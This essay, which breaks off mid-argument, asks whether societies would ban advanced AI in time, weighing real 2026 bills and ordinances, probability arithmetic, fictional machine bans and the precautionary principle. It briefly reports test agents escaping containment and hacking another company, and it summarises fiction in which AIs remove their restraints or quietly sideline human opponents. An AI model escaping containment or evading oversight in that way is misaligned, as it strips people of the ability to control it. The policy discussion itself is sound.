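# Whether societies would ban advanced artificial minds before they become dangerous

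## The question, the terms and the argument in outline

When people first hear that machines able to think and act for themselves might become dangerous, many answer that humanity would ban them in time. There is some reason to expect this, since governments require medicines to be tested before sale and enforce fire codes even in towns that have not burned for a century. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites many experts as putting the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%. It compares this with the nuclear industry, which takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. If people guard so carefully against the smaller danger, it seems natural to expect them to guard against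 the larger one too.

Most countries with nuclear power license it, so the comparison gives a good reason to expect strict rules but only a weak one to expect a ban. Scher and colleagues want a worldwide halt, but even they concede that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology and that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Others are more doubtful and think that rivalry between states, the profits at stake or late recognition of the danger will prevent any effective ban.

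The two camps can easily talk past each other, because "they would ban it" can mean two different things. It may mean only that some government will someday forbid some kind of AI, which is very likely. The much stronger claim is that the governments that matter will forbid the dangerous kind, early enough and for long enough. The expectation of a ban is reassuring only if this stronger claim is true.

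### Four meanings of "artificial mind"

An autonomous agent is an AI system that takes a goal, works out the steps and carries them out with little supervision. Companies already use such agents, which can do harm without superhuman intelligence. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* cites the episode as part of the background to the political debate.

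Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as a person across all kinds of mental work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all economically relevant domains", and adds that there is no generally agreed definition. The US senator Bernie Sanders was referring to superintelligence when he spoke of "an artificial mind smarter than any human" (quoted by Axios).

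Calling a machine "conscious" means that it feels something, whereas the other three labels describe what a machine can do. A machine might be very capable without feeling anything, or it might feel something but be harmless and not very intelligent.

An "advanced artificial mind" here means an AI system that can pursue goals across many fields, at or above human level, with little supervision. Such a system may or may not be conscious.

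A society can ban one of the four and allow the rest. Bloomington, a university city in Indiana, has partly done this. In June 2026 its council unanimously opposed research on AGI until such systems are safely aligned with human well-being (Indiana Public Media, *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards*, 2026). In November it voted for an ordinance to outlaw superintelligence in the city, which the city defined as technology "vastly outperforming any human" and able to improve itself (Sandweiss, *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, 2026). Dave Rollo, the councilmember behind both measures, insisted that the ordinance had nothing to do with the AI that local firms and the university were using. The reported definition did not include consciousness. Another society might forbid machines that can suffer, because it considers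 owning them cruel, and allow unfeeling systems of any power.

In practice these thresholds are harder to separate. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to arrive before superintelligence, and they worry that AGI could take over AI research itself. Each AI would then design a better one, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which they think might produce far more capable systems within months or a few years. Their draft therefore targets superintelligence but would halt progress earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. Anyone who proposes to ban only the most extreme systems has to decide how close developers may come to building them.

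### Ban, moratorium, regulation and de facto ban

Training an AI model takes compute, or processing power, mostly from specialised chips. Engineers measure the total in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Scher and colleagues sort training runs by that number.

The draft treaty forbids any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and a company cannot apply for a licence to exceed that limit. This makes the rule a prohibition, or ban, which means that it outlaws building or using something and offers no permit to do so. The limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly four times as much computation, so training it again from scratch would break the rules.

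If the run falls between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the company needs approval from the authorities, who also monitor the work. This is regulation, which allows an activity under conditions such as testing, licensing or liability for damage. Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the company needs no approval and nobody monitors it.

A moratorium is a prohibition that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. The draft treaty's upper limit is a moratorium by this definition, because the whole agreement is meant to last only until developers can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The same is true of the demand in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The statement calls for a "prohibition", but one that would end once scientists broadly agreed that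 developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported the project. How long a moratorium lasts depends heavily on who judges whether its condition has been met. The company in the example might wait six months if a single minister may make that decision, but a condition that is impossible to meet makes the moratorium in effect permanent.

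Now suppose that no rule forbids the company's medium-sized run, but approval takes four years and costs more than the model could ever earn. The company drops the plan, and so do its competitors. This is a de facto ban, meaning that the activity remains legal but regulation makes it so slow or expensive that nobody goes ahead. A forecaster who looked only for laws with "ban" in the title would miss it, and a society might well stop a technology this way without ever deciding to.

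Real proposals mix these forms. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill before the US Congress, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development, with a system of model reviews to follow. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI wants to ban deliberate superintelligence development and have companies demonstrate that other systems are safe before releasing them, according to a House of Lords speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). A legislature could pass only the milder half of such a package, and both supporters and opponents might still call the result a ban.

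### "Would" and "should", and what would count as success

Whether societies would ban advanced artificial minds before they become dangerous is a separate question from whether they should, though people often confuse the two. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments ought to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot", meaning a harmful but survivable incident that shows a larger danger to be real. This is a claim about what governments should do. If anything, it counts against the forecast that they will act in time, because someone confident that a ban was coming would have little reason to campaign for one.

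Roussel and colleagues draw the same distinction when they separate whether a moratorium is desirable from whether it is feasible. They find broad support for its desirability, citing a survey in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They note that most critics attack its feasibility. A person can therefore think a ban is an excellent idea but expect it never to happen, or think it foolish and expect politicians to pass one in a panic next year. The two questions are still connected, because voters and officials act partly on what they believe they ought to do. But support for a ban has to get through elections, ministries and negotiations before it becomes law, and it can fail at any of these stages.

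Even if societies do ban advanced artificial minds, as predicted, the ban may not deliver what people hoped for. It also has to work, and to be in place before the harm occurs. The Bloomington ordinance shows that these are separate achievements. The council passed it 7–0 on 4 November 2026, and fifteen days later the mayor, Kerry Thomson, refused to sign it. Askins (2026), in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*, reported that she feared for the local innovation economy, doubted the city's legal authority, and asked how it could enforce such a rule without monitoring private digital activity. Six of the nine councilmembers can override a veto. The ordinance came early enough, since by Rollo's own account superintelligence "hasn't yet arrived". But it could have offered very little protection even with the mayor's signature,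 because it covered distribution and deployment within the city limits and would not have applied to a company training a dangerous system in another state or country.

A preventive ban comes before a technology has caused the harm the ban is meant to avert, and a reactive ban comes after. For most technologies a reactive ban is tolerable, because it spares others even though some people have already suffered. It would be no use if the harm were extinction or a permanent loss of human control, because nobody would then be able to impose it. A ban that follows a warning shot is reactive, but it could still prevent the catastrophe. Many people who expect a ban "in time" probably have this sequence in mind, and it works only if the warning comes early and does limited damage.

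### Six premises and their arithmetic

The expectation that societies would ban advanced artificial minds before they become dangerous can be set out as six premises.

1. People recognise the danger in time. Enough of those with influence have to take it seriously while there is still something to prevent.
2. Lawmakers can define the forbidden thing. The definition must catch the dangerous systems and spare the ones that people want to keep, or else the law will be useless or intolerable.
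3. Enough people and governments want the ban. Alarm alone will not do, since alarmed people may prefer licensing, or may care more about jobs and prices.
4. Rivalry does not defeat it. The competition argument holds that no state or company will stop, because whoever stops is overtaken by one that does not.
5. Authorities can enforce it, which means finding those who break the rule and stopping them, including in other countries.
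6. The ban lasts as long as it is needed. If safe methods take decades to develop, a ban that collapses after five years has only put off the problem.

If any one of these fails, the expectation fails with it, at least in its strong form. The consequence is easy to underrate. Give each premise a generous 80% and treat the six as independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8 multiplied by itself six times:

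0.8<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.26

That is about one chance in four, even though each premise looked likely. If each premise had a probability of 90%, the probability of a ban would rise to 53%, and at 70% it would drop to 12%. A ban would be as likely as not if each premise had a probability of about 89%.

The 80% figure is only an illustration. The number of premises is also partly a matter of choice. Treating rivalry and enforcement as a single obstacle would leave five premises and, at 80% each, a result of 33%. Almost any prediction can be made to look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Still, the arithmetic shows that being fairly confident about each step does not justify being fairly confident about the whole argument.

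Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation. A single shocking event, say an AI system that shut down hospitals across several countries, could within weeks persuade the public that the danger is real, make reluctant governments willing to act and make rivals readier to deal with each other. Roussel and colleagues give a reason to expect the last effect. In their model of two competing states, pausing serves each state's own interest once the perceived harm from losing control is large enough relative to the benefit of winning. Rivalry would then weaken as recognition of the danger grew.

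Suppose, for example, that such an event has a 50% chance of happening, and that each premise has a 95% chance of holding if it happens and a 65% chance if it does not. Each premise still has an 80% chance on average, as before. But the chance that all six hold is now 74% with the event and 8% without it. These average 41%, so the overall chance has risen by more than half.

Meeting one condition for a ban can also make another harder to meet. Waiting for clear proof of danger makes the danger easier to recognise but may make a ban unenforceable. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more likely AI hardware is to spread and AI progress is to feed on itself, and some such developments would make it impossible to check compliance reliably. A frightening demonstration of what AI can do also shows how powerful it is, and some governments may conclude that they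 need it first. A broad definition of the forbidden systems is easier to police but likely to lose votes.

If each of six premises has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. It is 80% if the premises are either all true or all false, and zero if the failures are spread out so that at least one premise is false in every possible future. Zero is possible because six 20% chances of failure add up to more than 100%.

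One way to avoid this difficulty is to estimate the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones hold. For example, one estimate would be the probability that authorities could enforce a ban if the great powers had agreed on one. Multiplying these conditional probabilities is correct whether or not the premises are independent, and if each were 80%, the result would again be 26%. They may well be higher than 80%, since enforcement would be much easier than it is now if the United States and China had both agreed to stop. They are also harder to judge, because nobody has observed those conditions.

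### Where things stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no country appears to have a ban on superintelligence in force. A bill to ban it has been before the US Congress since September and has not become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with the same aim on 8 September. More than 70 members of the two Houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government was instead considering narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).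 Sobel's is a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The House of Commons chamber had scheduled its first debate on regulating advanced AI of any sort only for 19 November (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

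## How fiction imagines bans on thinking machines

Novelists imagined bans on thinking machines long before any legislature considered one, and most people have seen such a ban only in fiction. The stories differ considerably in when the ban comes, what it covers, who enforces it, what society gives up and whether the ban lasts.

### Butler's letter and the country that broke its machines

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had and would one day hold supremacy over the Earth. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, since they would need human hands to feed and repair them. The harm he described was subjection, which might be comfortable. His remedy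 was to destroy every machine immediately.

Butler then wrote that if people call this impossible, they prove that "the mischief is already done" and that they are already slaves. The letter is partly a joke (it also considers the prospects for courtship between steam engines), but people still make the argument in earnest. It treats any evidence that a ban would fail as evidence that people needed one, so nothing could count against the argument. It also equates dependence with servitude, but a city depends on its water pipes without being governed by them. Still, the more a society builds on a technology, the harder the technology becomes to give up, and people may discover how hard only when they try.

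In *Erewhon* (1872), Butler imagined a country that acted on the argument. He recalled in a later preface that he wrote the letter before any other part of the novel. The narrator crosses a mountain range into a land about as advanced as Europe in the twelfth or thirteenth century. A magistrate finds a watch on him, looks at it with hatred, and leads him to a museum of broken steam engines, old clocks and the remains of a railway carriage. Some four or five hundred years earlier (Butler gives both figures), Erewhon had better machines than Victorian England, but then a professor's treatise convinced the country that machines would eventually supplant humanity.

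Samuel Butler's Erewhon (1872) contains a clear example of a preventive ban. A professor argues for destroying the advanced machines before any has done the harm he fears. He says he fears none of the existing machines, only "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", and he admits the advanced ones are harmless. He also anticipates why people might refuse a ban. He expects most of them to accept any arrangement that brings better food and clothing at a lower price, and he observes that whoever neglects machinery falls behind in competition.

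The professor proposes destroying everything invented in the previous three hundred years. He does not ask for a total ban because he thinks people without any tools would die out within six weeks. After years of argument over a type of mangle, a laundry press that washerwomen liked, the country settles on 271 years, which is just long enough to include the mangle in the ban. With a cut-off date, lawmakers don't have to define a thinking machine, but they also ban many things that could never think. The law also forbids all further invention and punishes offenders as if they had typhus, which is a grave charge because the country treats illness as a crime.

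The professor's argument starts the ban, but a civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" settles it. The war reportedly halves the population. The anti-machinists win with the most modern weapons available, including several they invent during the fighting. They then wipe out all opposition, burn every engineering treatise and wreck the workshops.

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, the ban on machines holds once it is established. By the time the narrator arrives, breaches are so rare that officials can be lenient with a foreigner. Scholars have worked out what the old machines did, but none of them wants to switch one on. The Erewhonians also ban killing animals for food, and people immediately find ways around that ban. The law allows meat from animals that die naturally, which includes any that a dog has killed, so people breed unruly dogs. They also sell lambs with a certificate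 stating that somebody killed them in self-defence. Plausibly, the machine ban is easier to keep because nobody alive has ever used a steam engine, whereas everyone still wants meat and lives among animals.

Mountains also protect Erewhon from rivals, but that protection looks fragile once a European has found the way in. The Erewhonians hunt with crossbows and do not seem to use gunpowder, and the narrator ends the book seeking investors for a scheme to ship them to Queensland's sugar plantations.

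Butler's *Erewhon* imagines a preventive ban on machines brought about by an argument, but it is a satire and makes the ban look absurd. The narrator thinks the Erewhonians are "easily led by the nose" by any philosopher with a reputation for learning. This is a reason to be cautious about citing the novel as a sign that a good argument could bring about a ban.

### Herbert's ban after a revolt

Frank Herbert set his novel *Dune* (1965) more than twenty thousand years in the future, in an interstellar empire without computers. Thousands of years before the story begins, a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad destroyed the computers, thinking machines and conscious robots. Critics have often connected the name with Samuel Butler. The crusade lasted 93 years, according to DiTommaso's *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune* (1992). It left behind a commandment, "Thou shalt not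 make a machine in the likeness of a human mind", and a death penalty for anyone who makes or owns one.

Herbert said little about what provoked the revolt. In the first novel, a character explains that people handed their thinking over to machines, hoping to become free, but that this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI* therefore interprets the revolt as aimed at the people who designed and controlled the machines. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), Herbert added that people were repelled by how much machines guided them. The familiar version, in which the machines themselves enslave humanity for nine centuries, comes from prequels that his son Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson published after his death, between 2002 and 2004.

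The two versions call for different remedies. If the trouble is that a few people own the machines, a society could ban the machines, break up the owners' holdings, or put the machines under public control. If the machines themselves are trying to conquer humanity, changing their owners would not help. In both versions, though, people impose the ban only after the disaster, and they can do so only because enough of them survived and can still fight.

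In an exchange quoted by a reader on Goodreads, a Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit, an order of women with extraordinary mental and physical training, tells the young hero Paul Atreides that the commandment should have forbidden machines made "to counterfeit a human mind". That would be a narrower ban, because a counterfeit has to pass for a human mind, while a "likeness", the commandment's word, might be anything that calculates. The empire takes the broad reading and outlaws even simple computers, mainly through religion. The rule is in scripture and people grow up with it. A taboo of this kind needs few inspectors because neighbours and relatives enforce it.

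In Dune, humans take over the work computers did. Mentats train themselves to calculate and analyse, navigators of the Spacing Guild guide ships between the stars, and the Bene Gesserit pursue politics and selective breeding. The Reverend Mother sees this as a gain, saying that the Jihad "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop. DiTommaso argues that it also brought technology to a halt, confined the remaining knowledge to closed specialist groups, and deepened the inequality between trained elites and everyone else. He also notes that the assembly of noble houses is older than the Jihad, so the ban cannot explain the whole feudal order.

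In *Dune*, the replacements for computers also create a new dependence. The Guild's navigators need a drug that comes from a single planet, and Paul takes the throne by gaining control of the drug. People gave up computers so that nobody could rule them through machines, but they end up with a ruler who controls the drug their navigators need.

The ban lasts more than ten thousand years, though imperfectly. The planet Ix sells advanced devices that come close to violating it, and its people guard their methods. Like Erewhon, the empire has no serious rival outside the ban, because all known humanity lives under it.

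### Machines that stay legal, within limits

Isaac Asimov disliked stories in which robots turn on their makers, and in the 1940s he gave his robots three built-in laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless this conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. The manufacturer builds these laws into every robot's brain, so nobody has to police the owners.

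In Asimov's collection *I, Robot* (1950), most governments also ban robots on Earth between 2003 and 2007, except for research, because trade unions fear for jobs and some religious groups object. The ban comes before any catastrophe, but it is not meant to prevent one. The robots go to work in space instead.

The safeguards then fail in several stories. In "Little Lost Robot", robots on a secret government project keep dragging scientists away from mild radiation, so the project orders some without the clause about inaction. One of them hides among dozens of identical robots and becomes dangerous. In "Evidence", a politician wins an election after his opponent accuses him of being a robot, and Asimov hints strongly that the accusation is true. By "The Evitable Conflict", huge stationary computers called the Machines run the world economy and quietly sideline the people who oppose them. These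 computers look nothing like the walking, talking workers the law was aimed at.

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), companies may own AIs, and one AI has limited Swiss citizenship, but the law forbids AIs to become more intelligent. The Turing police, an international force with wide powers under treaties, watch for any attempt, and every AI carries a device that can destroy it. Of all these fictional rules, Gibson's comes closest to the limit on recursive self-improvement in some real proposals. The ban fails because the AI Wintermute can recruit people. It hires a disgraced hacker and a mercenary to remove its restraints, kills the three Turing agents who arrest the hacker, and merges with a second AI owned by the same family. Gibson leaves the consequences open, and human life seems to go on much as before.

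The first season of the television series *Star Trek: Picard* (2020) gives a clear example of a ban that follows an attack. Androids destroy the shipyard on Mars where they work, killing more than 90,000 people, and the United Federation of Planets bans synthetic life. A leading scientist leaves and continues the work on a hidden world. Fourteen years after the attack, it emerges that a secret group from the rival Romulan empire sabotaged the androids. Its members believed that synthetic life would one day bring annihilation, and they staged the massacre to get it banned. The Federation then lifts the ban. The plot illustrates a weakness in any policy that waits for a serious incident before acting. People who want a ban have a motive to stage such an incident, and later exposure can discredit the ban even if the danger is real.

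Cory Doctorow borrowed Asimov's title for his story "I, Robot" (2005) and took up a question Asimov mostly left alone, which is what stops somebody else from building a robot without the three laws. In Doctorow's North America, one company has a monopoly on robots, and all of them obey the laws. Maintaining this requires a police state that spies on its citizens and hunts for smuggled foreign technology. The rival power, Eurasia, allows robots without the laws and has pulled far ahead, and the main character, a detective, has an ex-wife who is a robot scientist and defected there. Competition of this sort led the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge to doubt that bans like the one in Frank Herbert's "Dune" could work outside fiction.

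Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", depicts a failed attempt to limit robot production. As robots make people superfluous, the universities petition for limits, but the manufacturer's shareholders refuse and governments want more robots for their armies. The robots then revolt and kill every human but one.

### How far the pattern holds

Of the six settings that have a ban or a legal limit (*Erewhon*, *Dune*, Asimov's stories, *Neuromancer*, *Picard* and Doctorow's story), only *Dune* and *Picard* clearly show a ban that follows a catastrophe. Other well-known settings would raise the share. In the 2003 revival of *Battlestar Galactica*, the ban on AI research dates from a war with robots, and a celebrated scientist calls it outmoded shortly before the robots come back. The tabletop game *Warhammer 40,000* has a similar taboo with a similar origin. Including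 these two makes it four out of eight, but the list is not a random sample.

Evasion is more common. People get around the ban, or it fails, in five of the six settings, all except *Erewhon*. Only Butler's and Herbert's bans last for centuries. Theirs are also the only societies with no outside rival, and the only ones where the victors destroyed the existing machines.

None of these stories shows a ban that follows a warning shot and then prevents the larger disaster. *Picard* comes closest, but Romulan agents who wanted a ban staged its warning shot.

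Some stories leave no time for a ban. In Fredric Brown's short story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect all the computers in the universe and ask whether there is a God. The machine replies that there is one now, and when a man leaps for the switch, a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses it shut. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a survey of early ideas about evolving machines, describes John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), in which a machine meets all of a people's needs until they lose the ability to look after themselves and begin to worship it. The machine concludes that its presence harms them, but its users never realize this.

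### What a story can be evidence of

Novelists choose whether the bans in their stories succeed, so those outcomes, unlike historical ones, are not evidence of how real bans would turn out. It is a mistake to infer that real bans would fail because fictional ones do, or that humanity would rise up in life because it does in *Dune*. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this mistake generalising from fictional evidence in a 2007 essay.

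Novelists also decide how a ban turns out partly by what makes a good plot, and a ban that works without incident gives the characters little to do. Suppose writers imagine 1,000 bans, of which 900 would succeed, and write up one in a hundred of the successes and half of the failures. Readers then get 9 stories of success and 50 of failure, so about 85% of the stories show a ban failing, although 90% of the bans would have worked. If only 100 of the 1,000 bans would succeed, the share of stories about failure rises to nearly 100%. A reader could therefore easily come across six failed bans in a row whether most bans would work or most would fail. These figures are invented, but any strong preference for stories about failure has the same effect.

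Fictional bans are also a skewed sample because writers shape them to suit their stories. Gibson needed a law for his hacker to break. Popular Science suggests that the Jihad in *Dune* was less a warning than a clever way for Herbert to avoid imagining AI in the distant future, which left him free to write about power and society. If so, the ban lasts ten thousand years because Herbert needed it to, and its length is not evidence of how long a real taboo would last.

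The stories also do not count as separate observations. Doctorow was answering Asimov, Asimov was reacting to the robot revolts of earlier fiction, and Herbert's Jihad carries Butler's name. By 1931 the magazine editor Hugo Gernsback was already complaining about writers who had humanity "rise in revolt and destroy all the machines" and return to the Middle Ages. A plot can become common because writers copy one another, and the copies add no evidence about what societies would do.

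*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a paper on the debate over superintelligence, argues that blockbusters have depicted increasingly irrational scenarios, such as the killer robots of *Terminator*, and that the public now associates the whole subject with them, even though most essayists on the risks explicitly reject the robot uprising. People who have absorbed those films may expect the danger to come from armed robots. They might then be confident about a ban for a poor reason, namely that such a threat would be easy to recognise.

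According to the same paper, though, some science fiction has greatly helped people understand how AI might behave and what its risks are. A story is not evidence of what will happen, but it can show how one thing might lead to another, and readers can check each step against the real world. Readers cannot learn from "Little Lost Robot" how often governments weaken safety rules for urgent secret projects, but the story gives them reason to ask who could grant an exemption from a ban and whether anybody outside would know. Doctorow's story does not establish that controlling robots requires a police state, but a supporter of a ban ought to be able to explain how enforcement would avoid one. The mayor of Bloomington raised a milder version of that worry when she vetoed her city's ordinance.

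Stories are also fairly good evidence of what people feared when they were written. O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert*, a study of the novelist, suggests that the Butlerian Jihad in *Dune* may have come directly from the fear of computers in the culture around him. Any forecast has to account for that fear, because people who have long found thinking machines sinister might be quicker to support a law against them.

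Fiction also gives people language for opposing AI. "Butlerian Jihad" has become shorthand for a popular revolt against AI, and Herbert's line about men with machines enslaving other men is circulating again on social media, as Popular Science reports. A ready-made name can help scattered critics recognise one another, but it may also put off the moderate supporters a law would need, since it refers to a holy war.

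People who use the phrase "Butlerian Jihad" do not all mean the same thing by it. *The Voice* (2024), a paper on what *Dune* can teach us about conversational AI, connects the Jihad with present fears about unchecked development by "unaccountable elites". *What Dune teaches us about human achievement and the dangers of AI*, published by the conservative American outlet The Blaze, presents it as a lesson in self-discipline, with people regaining control of their lives by resisting their own appetites. Someone could respond to the first reading by wanting to break up the AI companies, or to the second by giving up chatbots, without wanting a law against building advanced artificial minds. The phrase's popularity is therefore weak evidence that people would vote for such a law.

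## Why a society might prohibit instead of regulate

Societies usually regulate the technologies they fear. Regulation keeps most of the benefits, and lawmakers can tighten the rules if the first accidents show they are too loose. A ban gives up the benefits, so its supporters have to explain why this trial and error would not be enough. They argue that with advanced artificial minds, the first serious error might leave no chance to correct it, and that nobody should wait for proof of such a danger. This refusal to wait for proof is known in law and philosophy as the precautionary principle.

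### Precaution, weak and strong

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protective action. Part of its appeal comes from regret over cases where action came too late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger while the link to lung disease was unproven, and by the time scientists had proved the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

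A well-known weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures", though they may still decline to act for other reasons, such as expense. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. An AI company could not defeat a proposed rule under the weak version merely by pointing out that nobody has proved its system dangerous, and under the strong version it would have to show that the system is safe before going ahead.

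Any version of the precautionary principle must specify how bad the harm has to be, how good the evidence has to be, and what remedy follows. A version that prohibits anything that could conceivably cause injury would ban kitchen knives as well as chatbots. A version that applies only when specialists find an argument for human extinction credible, and then calls for any measure that does more good than harm, might require nothing more than safety tests.

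Precaution is therefore a reason to act early, but it does not settle whether to ban or regulate. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is already a general principle of international law. Combined with the human right to life, they argue, it obliges states to reduce the possible extinction risk from AI even though scientists disagree about how likely extinction is. But the duty they derive is a duty to regulate, which a government could meet with a licensing system.

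### The charge that precaution forbids everything

In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes the weakest versions of the precautionary principle as ones "to which no reasonable person could object". But he rejects the strong form, arguing in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that it "leads in no direction at all", because every option creates some risk to health or the environment. If regulators must avoid all such risks, they can neither allow an activity nor restrict it. A ban on advanced AI might leave a curable disease uncured for decades, so anyone who applied the strong form consistently would have to forbid the ban too.

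Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle useful only because they look at some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they overlook dangers that don't come easily to mind. This fits AI well. Anyone who has seen a film about a robot uprising can picture one, but it is harder to picture a patient who dies because a ban on AI delayed a drug by ten years.

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs replies that the strong principle shifts the burden of proof and does not require the removal of all risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the reply that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold, since most formulations apply only to severe dangers. Restricting the principle to irreversible catastrophe removes most of the contradiction. A society can later lift a mistaken ban on a useful technology, although people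 may have died without it in the meantime, but it cannot recover from extinction.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner worked out a restricted version of this kind in 2006. He started from maximin, the rule that one should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, maximin would keep people from ever crossing a road. Gardiner therefore limited it to cases that meet four conditions:

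1. Nobody can give reliable probabilities.
2. The people deciding care little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options include outcomes they could not accept.
4. The threat is realistic.

Advanced AI plausibly meets the first condition. In a later article, *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no good basis for choosing among them. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and enough specialists take the risk seriously to make it credible. The second condition is harder to meet. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

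The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, disagrees. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), he argues that people can have nearly all the benefits they really want from AI that stays within human understanding and control. If he is right, a ban on stronger AI would sacrifice little, and Gardiner's conditions hold. Those conditions fail if the cures and the growth depend on superintelligence.

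Another weakness of the restricted principle is that a ban might also lead to catastrophe, for instance if the authorities who enforce it build a permanent tyranny, or if a pandemic strikes that better AI could have stopped. Sunstein's objection then applies again, and people have to ask which catastrophe is more likely and which is worse. Sunstein's own position is fairly close to that of the advocates of precaution. He thinks strong protective measures against AI are reasonable when the probabilities are unknown, the catastrophe would be genuine, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

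### Building, pausing or banning: a worked example

Suppose a society can go ahead with advanced AI now, adopt a moratorium first, or ban it forever. Let the permanent ban be worth 0 and safe success 1. A catastrophe costs L, and going ahead now brings a 10% chance of one. The moratorium costs 0.1, because the benefits arrive late, and it halves the chance of catastrophe to 5%. The average value of each option is:

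- going ahead: 0.9 − 0.1 × L
- moratorium: 0.95 − 0.05 × L − 0.1
- permanent ban: 0

| L | Going ahead | Moratorium | Permanent ban | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.825 | 0 | Going ahead |
| 15 | −0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | Moratorium |
| 30 | −2.10 | −0.65 | 0 | Permanent ban |

The moratorium overtakes going ahead when L reaches 1, and the permanent ban overtakes the moratorium at 17.

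L is the value of everything humanity has and can expect to keep, divided by the value that safe superintelligence would add. If L is 0.5, success would add twice as much as a catastrophe would destroy. If L is 30, the loss would be thirty times the gain. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about a ban, because one thinks ordinary human life is short and full of illness and the other thinks it is already very good.

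They may also disagree about the probability. At L = 15, a 1% chance of catastrophe makes going ahead the best option (0.84 against 0.82 for the moratorium). At 15%, the figure Roussel and colleagues use in their model of two rival states, the permanent ban is best. The moratorium is best between 1.25% and 11.25%. A government that accepted the other numbers and was sure only that the risk lay between 2% and 10% could therefore choose the moratorium without a more exact figure.

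The moratorium's success depends on how much safety researchers reduce the risk while it lasts. If the risk stays at 10%, the moratorium lowers the payoff by 0.1, so it is worse than going ahead at every value of L. If they cut the risk to 1%, it is better than a permanent ban as long as L is below 89. Much of the disagreement between people who want a pause and people who want a permanent ban is therefore about whether the safety problem can be solved. The permanent ban's value of zero also assumes that everyone complies. If one country stops and another builds the system anyway, the first gives up the benefits of leading and still faces the danger.

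Strict maximin gives strange results here. The worst outcome of going ahead is a loss of L, and the worst outcome of the moratorium is a loss of L plus the 0.1 lost by waiting. Maximin ranks the moratorium last and the permanent ban first at any positive L, even at 0.5, where going ahead is worth 0.85 on average. The precautionary argument for a ban is only as strong as the argument that Gardiner's conditions hold.

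### What waiting costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to make the extinction risk from AI widely known, but his recent work focuses on the harm of delaying AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die fairly soon.

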